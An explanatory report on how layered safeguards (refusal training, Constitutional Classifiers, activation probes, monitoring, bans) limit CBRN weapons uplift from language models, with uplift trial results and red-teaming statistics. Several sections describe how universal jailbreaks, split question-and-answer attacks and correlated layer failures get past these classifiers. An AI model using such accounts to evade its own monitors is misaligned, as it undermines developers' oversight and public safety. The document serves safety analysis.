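# Do classifiers and monitoring around an AI model reduce the harm from dangerous weapons information?

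## Safeguard layers, jailbreaks and uplift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn a good deal of biology and chemistry from their training text. Most of that knowledge is useful to students, doctors and researchers, but some could help a person build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers therefore train their models to refuse requests for such help, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to answer anyway. The developers of the most capable models, among them Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have so far added three further safeguards. Separate programs block dangerous exchanges, staff and software review conversations afterwards and ban users, and developers give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions.

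Nobody knows how much a model's answers would help a real attacker, so it is hard to say how much danger remains when the model's refusals fail but the other safeguards still work. We can still reason about that danger, starting with what each safeguard does.

### One request, layer by layer

When a person with a science degree asks a chatbot for help with one step in making a biological weapon, the first obstacle is the model's refusal training. Developers show the model many examples of refusals, then reward it for the kinds of response that human raters prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak can still reach that ability. The model also has little information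 beyond the conversation, and it cannot check who is asking or why.

Even with a jailbreak that works on the model, a person must still get the request past an input classifier, a separate system that reads the user's text and can block it. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company sorted uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. An input classifier checks the question but not the reply, so it can miss a harmless-looking question that has a dangerous answer.

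An output classifier covers that gap by checking what the model writes. In the design that Anthropic (2026) describes on the web page for its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the classifier updates its score with every word or fragment of a word, so it does not have to wait for the full answer. It cannot detect the purpose of a request, and the same laboratory advice may serve a vaccine project or a weapon. A classifier strict enough to block all such advice would also block a lot of medical work, so developers block a narrower range of content. When Anthropic switched its classifiers on in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons, and the company did not intend them to block single, commonly available facts.

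If a dangerous answer gets past the filters, offline monitoring may still find it later in the logs. Users do not have to wait for the results, so developers can run larger models and more thorough checks. Anthropic describes a two-step version in which a cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Monitoring can also catch patterns that a filter on single exchanges misses, such as a user returning to the same sensitive subject for a month. It cannot block the answer that triggered it, and it works only on conversations that the developer can keep under its privacy rules.

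Monitoring can lead to an account ban, which stops further help through that account but does not remove what the person has already learned. A ban is also only as effective as the developer's identity checks, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that people can defeat these with stolen identities.

The last step is to repair the weakness, which protects against everyone who might have used the same jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting the classifiers takes 1 to 10 days in many cases, and weeks to months where an attack exposes a fundamental flaw. One method is to have a language model write many variations on the observed attack and train a classifier on them. By Anthropic's account, this works well against close relatives of the attack and less well against others. A jailbreak can't be repaired until someone notices it,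 so one that its finder keeps private and monitoring misses stays open. For that reason, the company also pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks that work across a whole domain, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

A vaccine laboratory may need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts such customers from certain blocks after checking the organisation, its security and its record. It then relies on that check, backed by monitoring, instead of those blocks to prevent misuse.

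The Frontier Model Forum sorts these measures by function into five groups. Refusal training belongs to "behavioral alignment", classifiers, monitoring and bans belong to "detection and intervention", and identity checks and vetted access belong to "access control". The other two groups do not act on the user's request. "Capability limitation" prevents the model from learning dangerous information, for instance by removing certain texts from the training data, or makes it lose that knowledge later. This is difficult because the same texts teach useful biology and a model may infer the missing part from what remains. "Supporting ecosystem" measures strengthen defences elsewhere in society, for example by having companies that make DNA screen their orders. The Forum also distinguishes measures by whether they apply in the model, in the system around it, or in society. Screening a DNA order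 works even if the buyer used a different chatbot, or none. However, when the Forum published its brief in July 2025, no law required such screening and some suppliers did not do it.

### Three questions about a jailbreak

News reports of a successful jailbreak often conflate three questions. The first is whether anyone can get a forbidden answer out of the model at all. Someone usually can with enough effort, but this alone is weak evidence of weapons risk, because a single answer is a small part of a long project and may be available in a library.

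Getting such answers reliably for weeks is much harder. Anthropic, which worked with outside biosecurity specialists on the question, expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for one question would not be enough for this, but a universal jailbreak, which works for most questions in a domain, would be. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks that also leave the answers accurate and detailed. In theory, a longer project favours the defender. Over three months, every further query is another chance to detect the misuse through monitoring, and if the developer fixes each weakness within ten days of finding it, the person may need several new jailbreaks before the end. If fixes take months, one jailbreak could outlast the project.

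Anthropic admits some doubt about this account, because a person might extract a good plan in a short session and carry it out without the model. The company provisionally left that case out of its main analysis as less likely, and concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. The gap matters more than its place in the report suggests, since monitoring, bans and repairs all act with a delay, leaving mainly refusals and real-time classifiers to protect against a single short session.

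The harm also depends on whether the model's answers change what a person can do in a laboratory. Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of completing the task with the model, compared with the other tools available. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of evidence for uplift: a model can score well on a virology quiz, people who use it can write better plans than people with only the internet, and people who use it can do better work at the bench. Each is closer to the real danger than the one before and harder to test. Bench work requires tacit knowledge that protocols often leave out, such as how a reaction looks when it has gone right. It also requires materials and a place to work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* counts physical access to laboratories and materials as a barrier,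 though not an absolute one.

### Residual risk as a product

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company decides whether a model is safe to release, requires an assessment of it for each model that reaches a dangerous level of ability. A simple way to set it out is as a product of four factors:

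residual risk = N × p × Δ × H

Here N is the number of people who try in a year, p the chance that any one of them gets sustained help from the model despite the safeguards, Δ the resulting rise in that person's chance of success, and H the harm a success would do. A single forbidden answer is relevant to the risk only as evidence about p.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

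| Case | N | p | Δ | H (deaths) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards | 100 | 20% | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 200 |
| New layer halves p, the rest unchanged | 100 | 10% | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 100 |
| New layer halves p, but stops only people who gained nothing | 100 | 10% | 0.2 points | 10,000 | 200 |

With the existing safeguards, 20 of the 100 people get sustained help. This help raises each person's annual chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points on average, which adds 0.02 expected attacks a year. At 10,000 deaths per attack, that is 200 expected deaths a year. If a new layer reduces the number of people who get sustained help from 20 to ten and nothing else changes, expected deaths fall to 100 a year.

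In the last row, the average uplift among those who get through also changes. Suppose that ten of the original 20 would have failed in the lab regardless of the model's help, while the other ten gained 0.2 points each. If the new layer stops exactly the first ten, half as many people get through but the expected toll stays at 200. This could plausibly happen because the people a new obstacle turns away are likely to be less skilled and less patient, and they may also be the least able to use the help. The reverse is possible too, since a skilled person has less to learn from a chatbot. A measured fall in successful jailbreaks therefore does not translate directly into a fall in risk, and a careful estimate would calculate the product for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

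A safeguard can also affect the other factors by changing how people behave. A visible block may deter some people from trying, which lowers N, but it may also teach a determined user to be more careful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an outright refusal can lead malicious users to vary their approach, making misuse harder to detect. It therefore treats monitoring as something that could replace some refusals as well as supplement them.

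None of this supplies the real numbers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route. It instead adopted a mostly qualitative standard, which was to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. Its policy has since become somewhat more quantitative, and the Risk Reports it introduced in February 2026 are supposed to quantify risk across all its released models. The formula is useful even with poor numbers, because anyone who claims that a safeguard reduces the risk must then say which factor it changes.

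### When layers multiply

Developers call this combination of safeguards defence in depth, and the case for it depends on the layers' failure rates multiplying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refusals fail on 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 10%. If the two failures are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both.

That result holds only if the two layers fail independently. The classifiers may miss far more than 10% of the requests that get past the model's refusals. If they miss 50%, then 5% of all requests get through, five times as many as the simple multiplication gives, even though each layer's overall failure rate is unchanged. A useful test therefore measures the classifiers against attacks that work on the model behind them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly this kind of figure from the company's own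 tests, a drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

Safeguard layers often fail together because the same company designs them around the same assumptions about how an attack would go. It trains the refusals, writes the rules for the classifiers and decides what monitoring should look for, so none of the three will cover a dangerous request that its specialists did not foresee. All three also rely on language models to judge text, so if one treats a dangerous text as ordinary research, the others may too. Repairs have the same problem, because the developer improves its classifiers using what monitoring and testers have already found.

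The Frontier Model Forum asks for safeguard layers with "uncorrelated failure modes," meaning layers that don't tend to fail on the same attacks. Another language model reading the same conversation can be fooled by the same prompts, so it adds less protection than you would expect from its test score alone. A DNA supplier checks the order rather than the conversation, so a jailbreak prompt has no effect on its decision.

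### Capability thresholds and precaution

Safeguards use computing power and block some legitimate work, so developers reserve the full set for models that reach capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developers' own policies call for stronger protection. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes these as "if-then" commitments, which require the company to take specified measures if a model has specified capabilities.

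Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. The older text covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policies, reports that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists in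 the world.

In OpenAI's framework, the nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that could carry out the whole production process without human intervention. Because the baseline for High is fixed at 2021, a model can be High even if other chatbots now offer much the same help, so the label does not by itself establish uplift over what an attacker could use today. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

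Whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Refusals make capability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a test question may well be able to answer it. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version without refusals, or correct for them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only. It is OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with looser limits on what it will answer. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The result was 85%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of High capability, and OpenAI classed the model as High.

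Anthropic and OpenAI both start on safeguards without waiting for proof that real people gain from a model's help. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. It wanted the protections ready before a model clearly required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. More recently, the news site gentic.news reported that Anthropic found its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections against both kinds of weapon.

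The argument for precaution is that an unnecessary classifier uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, whereas a missing one could, in the worst case, contribute to mass death. Strong safeguards on a model are therefore no evidence that the model gives real uplift. Better evidence takes a long time to gather. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is high. It helped support a large laboratory trial to settle the question and calls the results ambiguous, in large part because developers have released more powerful models by the time such a study ends.

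## How much models help novices: the controlled trials

Safeguards can prevent only the harm that a model would otherwise add. In the formula above, that addition is Δ, the rise in a person's chance of success. If Δ is close to zero, even a perfect classifier prevents very little. Two controlled studies from February 2026 tried to measure how much models help novices. The models made little measurable difference in the study done in a laboratory, but a large one in the study done at a computer.

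Researchers wanted such studies because models had become so good at written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. It remained unclear whether an untrained person could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

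### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants were randomly assigned either to a group with the internet and AI models (77 people) or to a group with the internet alone (76 people). Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

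The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in accurate pipetting and a measurement of RNA. The organisers stated the goals but gave no protocols, so participants had to find the methods themselves. They also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

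Participants in the model group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in the last weeks. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measures what a person might gain without them. The models presumably still had their refusal training, but the trial's harmless tasks would have given them little reason to refuse.

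On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
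| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference between the groups was in cell culture. It was not quite statistically significant across all participants, but it was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. This evidence is still fairly weak because the comparison excludes people who dropped out and the team did not correct for testing several outcomes. The model group also finished the task about six days sooner.

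Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task carries through to each later step. The pattern does suggest that models help people get started. With more than eight weeks, some of the model group might have gone on to finish the tasks, or they might have got stuck at the same final steps as everyone else.

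### What the trial can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without them) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data. At the bottom of that range, models would cut a success rate of 6.6% to 1.6%, and at the top they would raise it to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain, but it cannot distinguish a doubling from no effect.

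Far fewer novices succeeded than a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected. The panel predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed. The ratio between those predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not rule out the relative gain the panel expected. The team running the trial had also planned for much higher success rates. It later calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

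The team also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI models succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without them. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but it measures something different.) The estimated probability of some benefit, meaning a ratio above 1, is 85.5%. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, though the models could also have been a slight hindrance. A gain of more than 2.6 times is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

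The same analysis puts the gain for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying three separate gains of 1.4 would give about 2.7, so it would be a mistake to multiply the gain for one task across a whole project. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the models did not raise the success rate for cloning, where more than 80% of both groups failed.

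Δ counts percentage points, so the same ratio gives a different Δ depending on how likely a person is to succeed without a model. A ratio of 1.4 adds two points if that chance is 5%, but only 0.04 points if it is one in a thousand. To turn the trial's result into a risk estimate, we would need to know how likely a real attacker is to succeed without a model, which the trial did not measure.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The harmless virus was also easier to make than influenza. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and be more determined than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

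The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to pay for the study, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to design it. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial. The blind assessment and registered plan also limited the scope for bias, but the study found low uplift, a result the industry might welcome.

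### The computer-based study

Earlier studies had mostly looked at information and written plans. In 2023, Soice and colleagues reported that chatbots would give guidance on pandemic pathogens once users got past the refusals. In 2024, the research organisation RAND compared attack plans written with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference, although its participants had trouble with refusals. OpenAI ran a planning study that year with 50 experts and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. The models in these studies are long out of date.

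*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did one long coding or design task, with access to models assigned at random. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants with access could switch between o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude models and others.

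Access to models raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The model group did better on seven of the eight test sets and outscored human experts on three of the four with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. The comparison favors the novices, however, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI models, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half.

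The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people scored 53% with models and 58% without, though the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left people only having to interpret a source, not search for one. If they are right, some of the uplift on other exercises came from finding published information faster, and a patient person with a good library could achieve part of that uplift without a model.

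Their most worrying claim is that current safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use. They base this on the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards, which is thin evidence. A language model searched participants' written comments for complaints about refusals or filters, and anyone who had not complained counted towards the 89.6%. The suggested questions for those comments covered unhelpful or frustrating moments but did not mention refusals. Some of the test sets also cover ordinary laboratory technique, which a well-designed safeguard should allow. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, so the study provides very little evidence about those classifiers.

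Some models did refuse more sensitive material. When the team ran four models on the long virology exercise without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could try another model. The 89.6% figure is therefore best read as evidence that people working on difficult biology questions, with several models to choose from, seldom complained about safeguards. It does not measure how often a determined attacker would get past them.

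Zhang and colleagues also argue that misleading answers would often deter people better than refusals, but their study did not compare the two.

### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two studies, because their ranges barely overlap. The low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a gain of about 2.4 times from a starting accuracy of 5%, while the high end of the laboratory estimate for a typical task is about 2.6 times. The studies also measured very different things.

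In a written test, a participant can submit the model's answer as their own, while at the bench they have to carry out the advice themselves. About 80% of written-test participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once, so their scores partly reflect the model's knowledge. The models often did better without a human user. On a test of molecular biology techniques, for instance, the best model scored 49% on its own, and novices using models scored 25%.

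Novices also find it hard to tell when an answer is wrong. In the computer-based study, when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. A wrong step in the laboratory can waste days of work, and the models' advice on cloning often included incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct at about the same rate.

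Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models came to see them as less useful, while those without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

The cell culture results suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge may not keep novices from succeeding. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. It was also the task on which the models seemed to help most. Most people in both groups failed at cloning, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. Some of what held novices back was therefore wrong information, which better models could correct.

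The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues think getting good help may require more prompting skill than a four-hour course can teach. If so, their trial understates what an experienced user could gain from the same models.

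### What developers say about 2026 models

Anthropic has since made stronger claims about its newer models. In June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5, available only to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic reports its tests of both in its *System Card* (2026). It treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

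Anthropic's position on novices is more tentative. Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is partly a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited uplift to people who otherwise could not make such weapons, but acknowledges some uncertainty.

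Anthropic's main concern has moved to people who already have skills and money. HLTH (2026), a health-industry news site, quotes the company as worried about "well-resourced malicious actors" seeking help with highly risky biological research. HLTH also reports that both models completed a complex research task in gene therapy. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors.

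These statements are a developer's judgements about its own product and are weaker evidence of real-world uplift than a controlled trial. They are also compatible with the laboratory results, because the trial studied novices. A well-resourced team would already have a laboratory and trained staff who could spot a wrong sequence or a useless reagent, so the problems that seem to have held novices back would matter much less. The small effect that Hong and colleagues measured therefore offers little reassurance about skilled attackers, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested how much models help them.

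No one has published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, for novices or experts, so the best laboratory evidence on Δ concerns models that developers have since replaced. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as models and users improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that some forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. An uplift that large would be well outside the range that Hong and colleagues found for mid-2025 models. The forecasters presumably expect the risk to rise by less than the uplift because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and because some outbreaks would have other causes. Their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 trial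 and one another's predictions.

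## Constitutional Classifiers under red-teaming, 2025 and 2026

The laboratory and computer trials leave Δ, the rise in a person's chance of success, uncertain. Developers use classifiers to lower another factor in the formula, p, which is the chance that someone gets sustained help despite the safeguards. Anthropic has tested several versions of its classifiers by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The classifiers made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but skilled testers still found some, and none of the tests measures p.

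### How the first classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The name comes from its "constitution", a set of plain-English rules listing which kinds of content the classifiers should block and which they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list covers obtaining, making and using the most strictly controlled chemicals, while the allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. The team considers the allowed list essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifiers block.

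A helpful-only model writes the training examples, which are questions and answers on every subject in the rules, and another model removes any refusals. The team then produces more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks, and the classifiers train on harmless questions from contractors as examples of ordinary use. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

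The team trains both the input and output classifiers on this material. The output classifier's task is harder because it has to classify an answer that the model is still writing. At every token (a word or fragment of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that probability passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Nobody can take back text that a user has already seen, or restart an answer that the system has stopped, so a single high score decides the outcome. The training reflects this by gradually replacing the current score with the highest score so far:

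training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the beginning would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token in each answer.

The system can also block an answer after harmful text has already appeared on the screen. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it blocked 96.7%. A language model rated the text shown before the block as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

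### The first tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, it invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it answered. A language model graded each answer against a helpful-only model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high. The team estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of that range.

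Testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required answers about as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten because of a programming error, which would also have helped a real attacker, that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

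The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it too strict to sell. Its success is therefore weak evidence about a product that people would use.

To find out how much each layer contributed, the team ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system. The model without safeguards gave a passing answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model's figure is low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

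The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from a separate test of a cheaper and less strict version, which covered only chemical weapons. Researchers generated 10,000 attacks automatically, after discarding prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filtering is probably much of the reason that 86% of these attacks got past refusal training, compared with 14% of the testers' prompts. The classifiers reduced success about 20-fold in this test and 28-fold in the other, so the relative reductions are closer than the raw percentages, although the versions and pass marks differed. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

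Unlike people, automatically generated attacks do not adapt when they fail. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, 339 people passed the first question, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

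Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic later estimated that the four had needed 50 hours on average, and that each had needed at least 33.

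Four out of 339, or 1.2%, is not a sound estimate of p, because the 339 people had all beaten the classifiers once already and the figure leaves out anyone who failed at the first question. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without spending 50 hours themselves.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while an attacker could find out only by trying it. This feedback seems to have mattered, since participants needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

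The challenge may still overstate how well Anthropic's products resisted attack at the time. The company acknowledged in May 2025 that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they could be easier to beat.

### The 2026 version

The first design was weak because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. In further tests, people found attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes that Anthropic made in response to this problem and to the classifiers' cost.

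The first is an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together as the model writes. It resisted attacks better than the separate classifiers but cost about 50% more to run.

The team then divided the work into two stages to use less computing power. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but does not cause a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

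The third change was to replace the small classifier with a probe on the model's own activations. These are the numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

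In the probe's training data, the label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, even one that starts innocently. If the probe had to match that label at every token, it would learn to flag innocent openings. Training therefore gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. This also heavily penalises false alarms with high scores, because one is enough to interrupt a harmless answer. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training stops a single odd word from having too much influence.

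The probe also partly addresses the problem of safeguards that fail together. On about 7,000 conversations from human red-teaming, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone. However, the probe and the classifiers learned from similar training data, so a danger missing from the rules could still get past all of them.

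In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The decision on those cases rests on a weighted combination of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
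|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions at least half as well as a model without safeguards would. The rate therefore measures how often testers discovered such an attack. Because an attacker can use a single discovery many times, the rate does not measure how often harmful requests succeed.

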